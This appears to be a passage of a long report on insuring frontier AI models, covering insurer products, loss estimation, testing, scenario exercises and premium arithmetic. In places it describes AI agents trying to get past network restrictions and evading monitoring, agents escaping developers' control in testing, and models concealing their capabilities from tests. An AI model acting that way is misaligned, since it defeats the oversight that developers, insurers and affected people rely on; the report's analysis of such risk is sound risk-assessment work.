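| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than its seller promised, for example because its accuracy has declined | Companies that sell AI tools and guarantee their performance |
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents, such as leaked customer data or false tax information | Companies that sell agents, and the businesses that use them |
| Armilla | Liability for model errors such as invented facts, and a separate product warranty | Businesses that use AI, and sellers who offer the warranty to their customers |
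| Testudo | Liability claims over AI | Mid-sized companies |

The Munich Re policy is further from ordinary liability insurance than the other three. A company that sells, say, a fraud-detection model promises its customers a certain accuracy. If the model falls short, the company owes them compensation, and Munich Re reimburses the company. This cover, which Munich Re has sold since 2018, suits a model with one measurable task. A frontier model is harder to insure this way because people use it for thousands of tasks and the most serious danger is harm to outsiders, to whom the developer has promised nothing.

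AIUC's insurance comes closest to covering the risks of a frontier model, because it covers AI agents and bases its prices partly on how safe they are. Before a client can get better terms, auditors test whether they can make its agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. AIUC presents itself as part of an independent system of checks, but its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic, and the Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann is one of its investors.

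Each of these policies would cover only a small part of a frontier developer's losses. Munich Re and AIUC offer up to $50 million each, and Armilla has offered up to $25 million since January 2026. A developer that managed to buy all three at their full limits would have $125 million in cover, about 8% of what Anthropic agreed to pay authors in its copyright settlement. It might not collect the full amount for a single accident, because the policies cover different events.

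Some affirmative policies also exclude "black-box" systems, which the policyholder cannot explain, according to Bloomberg Law. Anthropic says in its filing that developers "cannot fully control any given output or behavior". An insurer could argue that a black-box exclusion applies to almost every claim a frontier developer makes.

George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the largest developers are willing to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from the impression that it is scarce, but the published limits support his claim, and Studer also says there is too little capacity.

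### Which AI losses insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products. Fourteen of the products are affirmative AI policies or additions to other policies, six are older kinds of policy such as cyber insurance, and six are exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people decided whether the product covered the threat, excluded it, was unclear about it or had no public position on it.

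| Result | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No public position | 969 | Not counted |

The 52.7% is probably too high, and Leung and colleagues call it an upper bound. Few insurers publish the full wording of their policies, so the study relied largely on what insurers say in public. Hallucination counted as covered if a product page mentioned it, even though the contract might contain conditions that rule out most claims.

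The study was also cautious about exclusions, counting the ISO forms as excluding only three of the 55 threats, compared with 39 for one of Berkley's clauses. Reading the ISO forms as broadly as that clause would exclude up to 36 more combinations and could lower the covered share to about 49%.

Several insurers say they cover hallucination, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, biased decisions and gradual decline in a model's accuracy. One customer's loss from these problems is usually a poor guide to whether another customer will have one. Cover is mostly unclear when staff use AI tools without permission, or when an attacker runs up a company's computing bill. Insurers mostly exclude or do not address claims that a company lied about its AI, as they have long done with deliberate misstatements.

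The study found no product that covers the combined losses when one widely used model fails at many companies at once. This gap matters most to frontier developers, because they would be the obvious defendants. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company, but he does not think they could afford 1,000 or 10,000 losses caused by one developer's mistake.

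Counting combinations also doesn't show how large the policies are. AIUC publicly claims to cover 44 of the 55 threats, more than any other seller, but its policies would pay at most $50 million, an eighth of the hospitals' loss.

### What developers pay for themselves

Citing people familiar with the policy, the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through Aon. That amount would not have paid the hospitals in full, and the figure is more than a year old. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which would mean paying claims out of the roughly $60 billion it had raised from investors.

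Anthropic paid $300 million towards its copyright settlement in 2025 and still recorded $1.2 billion as owed on June 30, 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*. A federal judge approved the settlement in July. The settlement does not cover authors who opted out, and Anthropic also faces suits from music publishers, Canadian news publishers and Reddit. The company disputes the unresolved claims.

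The money Anthropic could use to pay such claims comes mostly from its investors. thezvi notes that the company had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to sell shares and had spent little of it. Self-insuring this way avoids premiums, but shareholders bear the whole loss and no insurer examines the model before release.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability to a customer at what that customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to CSIS, and Anthropic offers comparable terms. If the logistics company in the hospital example had paid $2 million in fees over that period, it could recover at most $2 million from the developer under such a cap. Copyright claims are an exception because the large developers promise to protect customers against them. The cap would not bind the hospitals, but it gives the logistics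 company a strong reason to want its own insurance, just as its general liability insurer may be gaining the right to exclude AI.

A small developer has far less money of its own to pay claims with than a large one, so its specialist policy could provide most of the money available to a victim, if the policy covers the released model.

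## Estimating losses when there is no loss record

An insurer estimating the expected loss from a frontier release needs to know how likely each kind of accident is and what it would cost. Car insurers estimate both from millions of past claims. Nobody has comparable records for frontier models, and the accidents that worry insurers most have never happened.

### What makes a risk insurable

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses a list of conditions from a guide for insurance regulators. The more of these conditions a risk meets, the easier it is to insure, and a frontier release does badly on most of them. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but the conditions are standard.

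| Condition | Car accidents | Release of a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar units face the risk | Millions of cars | A small number of releases, each of a new model |
| Losses are independent | One crash rarely causes another | Many customers depend on the same few models, so one flaw can hit all of them |
| Losses are accidental | Few drivers crash on purpose | Criminals can misuse a model deliberately |
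| Each loss has a clear time, place, amount and cause | A police report and a repair bill | Damage may spread for months, and experts may dispute whether the model caused it |
| Someone can calculate the chance of loss | Past claims show it | There is no catastrophe to count |

The remaining condition is a premium that buyers can afford, which depends partly on how unsure the insurer is about everything else.

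The lack of independence has the largest effect on losses in a bad year. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI error. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If the errors are independent, the insurer will get around ten claims in a typical year, and more than 20 less than once in 500 years.

Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use one model, and the only danger is a flaw that hits them all together. Each company's chance of a loss is still 1%, and the insurer's expected loss is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other one. It also learns much more slowly, because after ten years it probably has no claims with which to correct its estimate, while an insurer with independent clients has about 100. According to The Royal Gazette, the reinsurance broker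 Gallagher Re advises reinsurers to treat AI as a risk to the whole market and to limit how much they could lose from connected failures.

### What forty clean releases prove

Suppose developers have released 40 frontier models and none has caused a catastrophe. If every release had the same chance p of causing one, the chance of 40 clean releases would be (1 − p)⁴⁰. Statisticians often set an upper bound on p at the value that would give such a record only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.05 puts this 95% upper bound at about 7.2%. Even if each release had a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe, 40 clean releases would still happen about one time in 20.

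Getting the bound below 1 in 1,000 would take 2,995 clean releases, or more than 57 years at one frontier release a week. Dividing three by the number of clean releases gives a good approximation of the bound. A record of 40 clean releases is compatible with both a 7.2% chance of catastrophe per release and a 1 in 1,000 chance. For an insurer covering a catastrophe that would cost $10 billion, the expected loss per release is $720 million at the higher chance and $10 million at the lower.

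The most likely value may be far below the upper bound. But with so little data, a best estimate depends largely on what people assumed about the chance before looking at the record. Two assumptions that statisticians often use when they know nothing about a chance lead to estimates of 2.4% and 1.2% after 40 clean releases. An underwriter who started out believing that one release in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe would hardly change that view after seeing the same record.

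The calculation also treats all 40 models as equally dangerous, which is hard to defend. Perhaps only the last five could carry out a serious cyberattack without an expert's help. If so, only those five releases count towards the record for that danger, and the upper bound is 45%. In April 2026 the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve gathered leading banks to discuss the threats of one new model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). They evidently did not consider the clean record of earlier models enough evidence that the new one was safe.

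The record of earlier models could also overstate a new model's risk, since developers add safeguards as well as capabilities. A release can be counted as harmless only after any harm has had time to appear. A model released last month has had little time to cause harm, and copies of open weights may do damage years after the developer posted them.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues warn in *Dark Speculation* (2025) against what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing worse can happen than the worst thing that already has. To avoid this mistake, an insurer has to look beyond the loss record to causal models, near misses, expert estimates, tests and loss scenarios.

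### Breaking an accident into steps

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened by dividing it into steps, some of which happen often enough to count. Take the agent that wiped the hospital records. The figures here are again invented:

1. Customers give the model 10 million long tasks a year.
2. In one task out of 100,000, the agent tries to get past its network restrictions. That makes 100 attempts.
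3. Monitoring misses one attempt in 50, so two go unnoticed.
4. One unnoticed attempt in 100 causes $400 million of damage.

The result is 0.02 accidents a year, the 2% chance in the earlier example. The developer can count the tasks and the attempts it detects, and it can test its monitoring by planting attempts and seeing how many it detects. The last step is much harder to estimate because it depends on the security of other people's systems.

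Errors in the steps multiply. If each of the three fractions could be three times too high or too low, the expected loss could be anywhere from $0.3 million to $216 million a year, instead of the $8 million calculated earlier. It would reach those extremes only if all three fractions were wrong in the same direction. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and a range from about $1 million to $54 million is more realistic. That range is wide, but much more useful than the bound from 40 clean releases.

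The steps may also be connected, which is a worse problem. An agent that is good at breaking into networks may also be good at hiding what it does. If monitoring misses 20% of the attempts that matter rather than 2%, the accident is ten times as likely. A causal model also leaves out any route to disaster that its builder didn't think of.

### Learning from near misses

The nearest thing to a loss record for runaway agents is the 80 or more occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. None was a catastrophe, but by the same arithmetic as for releases, 80 such incidents show only that fewer than about 3.7% turn into one. The chance of at least one catastrophe in another 80 incidents would be about 8% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000, and about 0.08% if it is 1 in 100,000.

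An insurer would also need to know how many agent runs produced the 80 incidents, and what OpenAI counted as losing control. A developer that watches its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't, so an insurer that charged by the number of reports would penalise the more careful company. Some of the incidents may involve models without the safeguards that customers get.

Incident reports are probably most useful for correcting a causal model. For example, the four steps above treat each agent's attempt as a separate event, but in the attack on Hugging Face, many agents acted together. An insurer should add this possibility to its model, because monitoring that usually catches one agent may fail when hundreds act at once.

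### Asking experts

For some steps there is no data, so the insurer has to ask experts. It can reduce the worst errors by asking each expert separately, asking for a range as well as a single number, and checking how well the same experts do on questions whose answers are known.

The insurer then has to combine the experts' answers, and the result depends on the method. Suppose three experts put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The ordinary average is 0.37%, while the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.1%. If the insurer thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, it should use the ordinary average, which depends mostly on the highest estimate.

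Experts disagree widely about how likely an AI-enabled catastrophe is. Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026) reports that Williamson, chief executive of the reinsurer Everest, was asked about fears that an AI capability would let hackers bring down Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. He called this "way, way, way out of the tail" and expects AI to help security as much as it harms it. If a cloud failure cost $50 billion, an insurer who expected one every 100 years would put the expected loss at $500 million a year, while one who expected one every 10,000 years would put it at $5 million.

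Williamson spoke in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The attack came nowhere near bringing down a cloud provider, but it happened without a human attacker, and Williamson's reported argument was about what bad actors could manage.

### Tests as evidence for an insurer

Test runs are much easier to collect than releases. A model that completes 3,000 runs without doing anything dangerous has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000 runs. If customers gave it 10 million tasks a year, it could still fail as many as 10,000 times. The bound applies to customers' tasks only if those tasks resemble the tests and the model behaves the same way in both. Carpenter and Ezell point out that open-ended testing can't fully reveal the risks of a system that conceals what it can do.

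In June 2026 Gallagher Re published a report on whether insurers could use such tests. According to Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*, the report finds that current methods of measuring AI performance were not designed for underwriting and are "not fit for that purpose". Underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk and on what terms. Pocock, in *Anthropic's Fourth Way*, argues that these methods will have to change significantly before they can support an insurance market.

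According to Mixides (2026), in *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*, developers mostly assess their models with benchmarks, which are standard tests that score a model on fixed tasks. Benchmark scores don't show what an insurer wants to know, which is how a model fails, how often, and whether it will fail for many clients at once. Developers also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which raises the scores without necessarily making the models more reliable and can hide real differences between them.

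Gallagher Re also objects to restricted releases. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected partners, so most insurers could not have it tested. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluated the model and published its findings, but Gallagher Re says insurers need wider independent access. Pocock says nobody can meaningfully price the risk of a model that outsiders can't evaluate. He fears that insurers will instead charge extra for their own uncertainty, or assume that a large, well-known developer is safe.

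He is right that restricted access makes a model harder to judge. It also makes the model less risky to insure in some ways, since it has few users and the developer can cut them off. An insurer could reasonably prefer a restricted model it has never tested to an open one that anyone can test and misuse. Gallagher Re makes money by arranging reinsurance, so it would gain from a larger AI market, but its complaint about benchmarks doesn't depend on that interest.

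Better tests would use realistic inputs and deliberate attacks, and would continue after release as the model changed. Gallagher Re wants them to measure how often a model invents facts, whether it makes the same decision twice, and whether its failures are likely to occur together. These measurements would help, but someone would still have to translate them into financial losses. Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* that a test result has to predict how often losses occur and how large they are, and that an insurer must then be able to model those losses across all its clients. Proeve has seen no public demonstration of this.

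An insurer could try to link test results to claims by recording the results for several hundred clients and waiting to see which of them made claims. Armilla has based its underwriting on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems, so this might take only a few years for common errors in ordinary business products. It wouldn't work for catastrophes, because there would be no claims to compare with the test results. For catastrophes, test results can only supply numbers for a causal model, such as how often monitoring misses an attempted break-in.

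Proeve also thinks a test loses its independence when the tester sells the insurance, as Armilla and AIUC do. An insurer that tests too generously would normally pay for its mistake in claims, but established insurers put up most of the money behind these two companies' policies, so the testers have less to lose. A separate testing company would avoid this conflict, but it would have a different one if developers chose it and paid its fees.

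### Pricing events that nobody has seen

Insurers can also start from the disaster and work out what it would cost. Carpenter and Ezell divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. The aim is to imagine more of the last group before they happen.

A public or private agency first writes a detailed account of a possible catastrophe. Underwriters then estimate how likely it is over a given period and what it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with what is known about real events, publishes the account and the estimates, and then writes another account. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down.

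An underwriter can use this much detail to estimate losses. The number of passengers helps determine the medical costs, and the closure of the subway determines part of the lost income. The account also lists points at which someone could have stopped the attack. The AI developer's insurer would also have to estimate how much of the cost a court would make the developer pay.

The paper includes a formula for what an analyst misses by relying on history alone. Let λ be the yearly frequency of an imagined kind of catastrophe, ξ its average cost, and π the share of the danger the analyst notices anyway. The analyst's estimate differs from the full one by (π − 1)λξ. If the catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average and costs $50 billion, the full expected loss is $1 billion a year. An analyst who notices a quarter of the danger will estimate $250 million, which is $750 million too low.

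The formula compares the analyst's estimates with the underwriters' rather than with the truth, so it shows that the analyst is wrong only if the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors, which make the estimates less precise but average out to zero. Shared errors would not average out, so asking more underwriters won't help if they all read the same frightening story and overrate its likelihood. The paper calls this problem hyperanxiety and recommends keeping the people who write the stories independent of those who put numbers on them. It also acknowledges the opposite danger, that people who have imagined many disasters may come to think they have imagined them all.

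Even for one type of event, cost estimates vary with the losses they include. Trout collects seven estimates from 2014 to 2023 for a catastrophic cyberattack. For the United States, they range from $23.8 billion, which covers only insured losses, to $1.1 trillion, which covers losses to the whole economy over five years. Trout thinks the estimates may agree to within a factor of ten once such differences are removed. An estimate of insured losses would understate what a developer could owe, since a court can also make the developer pay for losses that the victims had not insured.

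### The Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise

The US government already requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical disasters. Under a law passed after the attacks of September 2001, it pays most of the insured losses from terrorism above a certain level. Each year the Treasury collects information from insurers about what the government might owe, through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program's data call, which began in 2016 and became compulsory in 2017 for all but the smallest insurers. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, according to Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit.

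Each call contains a new scenario (Federal Register, 2026). In an earlier one, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and the scenario specified the street corner, the wind speed and the area affected. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists hijack a cargo plane full of fuel and explode it over data centers in Virginia. At about the same time, they launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider, which restores service within a week. Insurers estimate their total losses, including property damage and disability claims, and how much of that total they, other insurers and the government would each pay.

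One modelled attack on nuclear power plants produced losses of more than $240 billion. The U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) also models ransomware attacks on an email provider and on a computer operating system, and the failure of an authority that issues security certificates to websites. These events resemble the failure of a frontier model more than the Atlanta bomb does, because in each of them many companies depend on one supplier.

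The program spends between $4 million and $7 million a year, which covers more than the data call. Insurers also spend an estimated 51,070 hours a year on the forms, or about 50 hours for each of 1,015 respondents, according to PolicyRisk's *Treasury Seeks Insurer Data on Terrorism Risk Program*. At an assumed $100 an hour, that time would add about $5 million a year to the cost.

### A data call for AI

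Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit want the government to set up a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Lloyd's has run its own disaster scenarios for decades, but 57 firms took part in 2023, compared with an estimated 700-plus that answered the Treasury's call in 2017. Insurers probably wouldn't share their underwriting skills this widely unless the government made them.

The main objection, which the proposal acknowledges, is that an AI catastrophe could be global and one disaster could set off others, so a scenario about a few buildings in Virginia may be a poor template. The proposal replies that much of the work would still apply. A pathogen makes people ill in the same way whether or not an AI model helped to design it, and insurers already know how to estimate medical costs and lost business. The proposal adds that people considered terrorism uninsurable in the autumn of 2001,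 and that the United States now has a thriving market for terrorism insurance. But the government supports that market, so its success doesn't prove that better estimates would be enough to make AI risks insurable.

They also expect the exercise to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give less weight to implausible disasters. The terrorism call can't do this in its present form, because it collects insurers' estimates of what an event would cost but not of how likely it is. An absurd scenario would get a cost estimate like any other. An AI version would also have to collect probabilities, as the procedure in *Dark Speculation* does. The probabilities would be weaker than the cost estimates. Insurers have paid for fires, injuries and closed businesses many times, but that experience gives them no particular insight into how often an AI agent will escape from its developer.

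The forms would need changes too. The Treasury can give the coordinates of an explosion, and an insurer can look up which of its clients have buildings nearby. To estimate its losses if one AI model failed, an insurer would need to know which clients use that model, directly or inside other companies' software, and few insurers are likely to have asked them.

Policies that cover AI losses without mentioning AI create another gap. In its *2026 TRIP Data Call Instructions* (2026), the U.S. Treasury tells captive insurers to leave the equivalent "silent" cyber cover out of the cyber insurance worksheet. That is sensible for measuring the market for cyber policies. But Aon estimates that most insured AI risk is silent, so an AI data call that used the same rule to estimate losses would miss most of what insurers might have to pay.

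### How insurers did with earlier unknown risks

Trout reviews how insurers priced four catastrophic risks that were new at the time. He concludes that insurers do well with risks they recognise but can't measure precisely, and fail badly with risks they have not thought of.

Trout's best example is nuclear power. A 1981 study used insurers' premiums to calculate the accident rate they implied, which was serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). The government's Rasmussen Report of 1975, which relied on a detailed causal model, had put the rate at once in 20,000. Trout reports that a 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. It doesn't take many accidents to decide between estimates this far apart, because the chance of at least one serious accident in 400 reactor-years is 2% under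 the official estimate and 63% under the insurers'.

The insurers may have had evidence that the Rasmussen Report lacked, because the report was published before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the 1981 study came out two years after it. A premium also has to cover expenses, profit and some margin for error, so a frequency calculated from it can come out too high. Neither point easily explains a fiftyfold difference. The comparison is still a warning to anyone who relies on a causal model, since the official experts had a far more detailed one than anybody has for AI.

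American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that covers US plants, inspects each site and charges more for those it considers riskier. Its ratings agree fairly well with those of the industry's regulator. Its members have passed less of the risk on to reinsurers over the years, which suggests they have become more confident in their estimates. But the pool's maximum payout has hardly risen since 1957 after adjusting for inflation, so insurers have never had to price the worst nuclear accident in full.

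Insurers fared much worse with terrorism. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks then cost them $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply, and Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover as it had before.

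Trout classes this as a risk that insurers had not foreseen, which is true of its scale. But he also notes that American insurers reacted little to earlier attacks in the United States and elsewhere, which had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They knew that terrorists bombed buildings but continued to cover that risk without charging for it.

Life insurers had modeled how an epidemic would affect death rates, and they came through the COVID-19 pandemic fairly well. Property insurers lost heavily on business interruption policies because they hadn't expected governments to close businesses for months. They too had considered the risk of a pandemic, but many believed that their policy wording excluded it, and courts ruled against them.

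Trout's other example of success is cyber insurance. In 2017 the NotPetya malware cost insurers about $3 billion, yet their loss ratio on cyber policies that year was only 32.4%. Trout says a ratio below 40% suggests that insurers are charging too much, so the figure is better evidence that they were cautious than that they estimated losses accurately. He acknowledges that limits and exclusions also protected them from the largest losses.

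Cyber loss ratios then jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent staff home to work on poorly protected networks, so he counts these losses among the failures to foresee a pandemic. Proeve remembers those years for a wave of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. He says insurers had taken clients' word about their security, but about half the time the clients hadn't properly set up the protection they claimed to have. Ransomware was already a well-known danger because the WannaCry attack of 2017 had used it. If Proeve is right, insurers badly mispriced a risk they had already recognised.

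Trout's rule therefore needs to be narrower, because recognising a risk was not enough. Insurers did well when they had also modelled the risk separately and limited what they would pay. Trout adds that governments and markets missed the same disasters. This is a fair defence of insurers' judgment, but insurers still have to pay the claims.

Frontier AI should be manageable by the simple version of his rule, because insurers have already heard of the possible AI catastrophes that Carpenter and Ezell's paper lists, which include disrupted infrastructure, power failures, new pathogens and military escalation. But general liability insurers don't price AI risks, according to Lockton Re, which leaves them roughly where they were with terrorism just before the September 11 attacks. An insurer that writes a specialist policy for a developer will at least have studied the model, while the hospital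 group's property insurer may never have considered that it covers AI risks.

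## Turning an estimate into a price

An insurer that charged only the expected loss could not pay its staff, and its shareholders would earn nothing for putting their money at risk. The premium has to cover four things:

Premium = (E + rK + U) ÷ (1 − x)

E is the expected loss under the policy. K is the capital the insurer holds against a bad year, and r is the return shareholders want on it, beyond what the money earns in safe investments. U is a charge for the possibility that the estimate of E is wrong. Dividing by 1 − x covers expenses such as commissions and salaries, which take a share x of the premium.

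Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, multiply their factors together instead of adding them as this formula does. They start with the severity of an incident, its probability and the client's use of AI, then adjust for the system's design and the client's industry. Finally, they apply a loading for accumulation, the danger that one cause produces claims from many clients at once. Four of them work for AIUC, and others work for insurers and brokers. They mainly consider companies that build on frontier models or use them, and an insurer can have thousands of such clients. In a catastrophe policy for a frontier developer, the loading would make up most of the price, but they give no formula for it.

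### Why capital costs more than the expected loss

The insurer in the earlier example has 1,000 clients, who could suffer either independent errors or one shared flaw. Its expected loss is $10 million a year in both cases, but it needs far more capital to cover a shared flaw. The actuarial text *Mathematical Methods in Reinsurance* uses the example of a rule that sets capital at the average result in the worst 1% of years. Claims in those years average about $19 million with independent errors and $1 billion with a shared flaw.

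If shareholders want an extra 10% a year on their capital, the first insurer needs about $2 million for them and the second needs $100 million. Before expenses, the first insurer's clients would pay about $12 million in total and the second's would pay $110 million, for the same expected loss.

Rodney Kreps derived a formula for this kind of charge in *Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus Requirements*. The charge depends on how much the new contract's losses could vary, how much the insurer's existing business varies, the chance of ruin the insurer will accept, and the return it needs on the extra capital. He found that market prices were consistent with this approach.

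Insurers can usually charge less by pooling risks. *Premium Calculation Implications of Reinsurance Without Arbitrage* gives the example of an insurer that wants a proportionally larger margin for covering one truck driver than for covering 100 together, because the group's losses are easier to predict. But a reinsurer could take on many single drivers, charge less for each and still make a safe profit, so competition should remove the difference. No reinsurer can do this with frontier developers, because there are few of them and their models may fail in similar ways.

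A large reinsurer can still spread its capital over unrelated risks. A hurricane and an AI accident will rarely happen in the same year, so the same money can back both policies. This should make the capital charge lower than for an insurer that covers only AI.

### One policy at three prices

Suppose a developer wants a policy that pays $500 million if a defined catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise. The insurer sets its capital by the 1% rule, pays an extra 10% a year for that capital, and spends 20% of the premium on expenses. For simplicity, the example doesn't count the premium as money available for claims, although doing so would reduce the capital needed. The table leaves out the charge for uncertainty for now.

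| | Chance of 0.2% a year | Chance of 1% a year | Chance of 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $1 million | $5 million | $25 million |
| Capital held | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Capital charge | $10 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Expenses | $3 million | $14 million | $19 million |
| Premium | $14 million | $69 million | $94 million |
| Rate | 2.8% | 13.8% | 18.8% |

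If the annual probability of the catastrophe is 0.2%, it occurs in only a fifth of the worst 1% of years, so the rule requires $100 million in capital. If the catastrophe happened, the insurer would have to take the other $400 million from capital it holds against other risks.

The capital charge is ten times the expected loss at a risk of 0.2% or 1%, and twice the expected loss at 5%. Between 1% and 5%, the expected loss rises fivefold but the premium rises by only 36%, because the insurer already holds capital for the full limit at 1%. This also weakens the reward for safety, since a developer that halved its risk from 5% to 2.5% would pay only about a sixth less.

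The evidence can hardly distinguish between a 0.2%, 1% and 5% annual chance of a claim. A record of 40 clean releases rules out none of them. Selling the policy and waiting for claims wouldn't help much either, because the insurer could easily go ten years without one. The probability of that is 98% if the annual chance is 0.2%, 90% if it is 1%, and 60% if it is 5%.

### Charging for a doubtful estimate

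Suppose the insurer considers the three chances equally likely. Their average is about 2.1%, which makes the expected loss $10.3 million. That is $5.3 million more than the expected loss at the middle figure of 1%, because the 5% possibility raises the average. Adding this difference as the uncertainty charge increases the premium based on a 1% chance from $69 million to about $75 million.

After ten years without a claim, the insurer should put slightly more weight on the lower chances. The expected loss would fall to $8.2 million and the premium would fall by about 3%, to about $73 million. Even that small discount assumes the danger stayed the same while the developer repeatedly replaced its models. A claim in the first year would have a much larger effect. It would make the 5% figure by far the most likely of the three and raise the premium to about $89 million.

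The charge should probably be larger than $5.3 million if the insurer sells the policy to several developers. Adding clients reduces the risk from bad luck, but not the risk that the insurer's estimate is too low, because that error would apply to every client. Suppose the insurer has ten clients, and an accident at one has no effect on the others. If it knew that each had a 2.1% chance of a loss, the chance of three or more losses in one year would be about 0.1%. If all ten have the same chance but the insurer doesn't know which of the three figures it is, the chance of three or more losses is about 0.4%.

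Trout adds that first prices for a new risk tend to be high, partly because it isn't clear what the policy covers. For frontier models, an insurer would also have to charge more because liability law is unsettled. A court could hold a developer liable for a kind of harm that the insurer had left out of its estimate.

### What insurers say they would charge

No insurer publishes a price for catastrophic AI cover. The figure in the last row below comes from Trout, who bases it on conversations with insurers, not on a recorded sale. According to a note at the top of *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), he finished the research before joining AIUC. The other two rates are his figures for typical policies.

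| Cover | Rate | Yearly premium for a $100 million limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05% to 0.5% | $50,000 to $500,000 |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3% to 3% | $300,000 to $3 million |
| Catastrophic AI cover, up to a few hundred million dollars | 6% to 10% | $6 million to $10 million |

The lowest AI rate, 6%, is twelve times the highest typical cyber rate. Part of the gap exists because cyber insurers exclude many catastrophes or pay only small amounts for them. Trout also notes that very large and complex cyber risks occasionally cost ten times as much as usual to insure, or up to 5% of the limit. A frontier developer is a large and complex risk too, so 6% is less unusual than it looks in the table.

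The rate alone doesn't show how dangerous insurers think frontier models are, because it also depends on the return investors require on their capital. On a $500 million limit, the quoted rates of 6% to 10% come to $30 million to $50 million a year. Under the worked example's assumptions, without an uncertainty charge, an insurer would charge that much if it put the chance of a full loss at about 0.4% to 0.7%. But some investors accept a much lower return. An older World Bank study of about 250 catastrophe bonds found a long-term price of 2.69 times the expected loss, according to StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*. With that multiple and the same expenses, the quoted rates would imply a chance of about 1.8% to 3%.

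Insurers price ordinary technology policies more crudely. Proeve writes in Insurance Thought Leadership that an AI company can buy standard errors and omissions cover with an AI clause, and that the insurer sets the premium by revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, as it would for a payroll tool. These measures go out of date quickly. Anthropic took in $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IT Masters Mag, so a premium based on 2025 revenue would have been far too low for 2026.

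Trout and colleagues would rather measure how much the client uses AI. An AIUC analysis in their report estimates that from 2023 to 2025, use of frontier AI grew by about 350% a year while incidents roughly doubled each year, so incidents per use fell by around 80% over the two years. If incidents double steadily during a policy year, an insurer that bases its price on the first day's rate of incidents will collect about 30% too little. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and they mostly concern everyday misuse and harmful output, not catastrophes.

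### Whether a developer would notice the price

Trout doesn't expect insurers to offer much more than $500 million of cover. He nevertheless considers a requirement for $2 billion, and says that the major developers could afford it. At 6% to 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. This extrapolates from insurers' rates for a few hundred million dollars of cover. The true rate could be lower, because fewer accidents would use up the whole limit, or higher, because insurers would have to commit far more capital to a single client.

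Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, citing Bloomberg. That is about $183 million a day, so the yearly premium would be roughly one day's revenue. If revenue held at that pace for a full year, the premium would be between 0.2% and 0.3% of revenue, and at most about 3% of adjusted operating profit. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. But thezvi explains that the loss came from revaluing notes after the company's value rose, and that cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion.

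A company this rich could pay the premium without changing its plans. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the premium would cost at most about 3% of revenue. The price alone is therefore unlikely to make the largest developers more careful. They would have more reason to change their plans if they needed the cover and no insurer would sell it.

The same rates could keep a small developer from releasing a model at all. A company with $50 million in revenue would pay $6 million to $10 million, or 12% to 20% of its revenue, for a $100 million limit.

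### When the least cautious insurer wins

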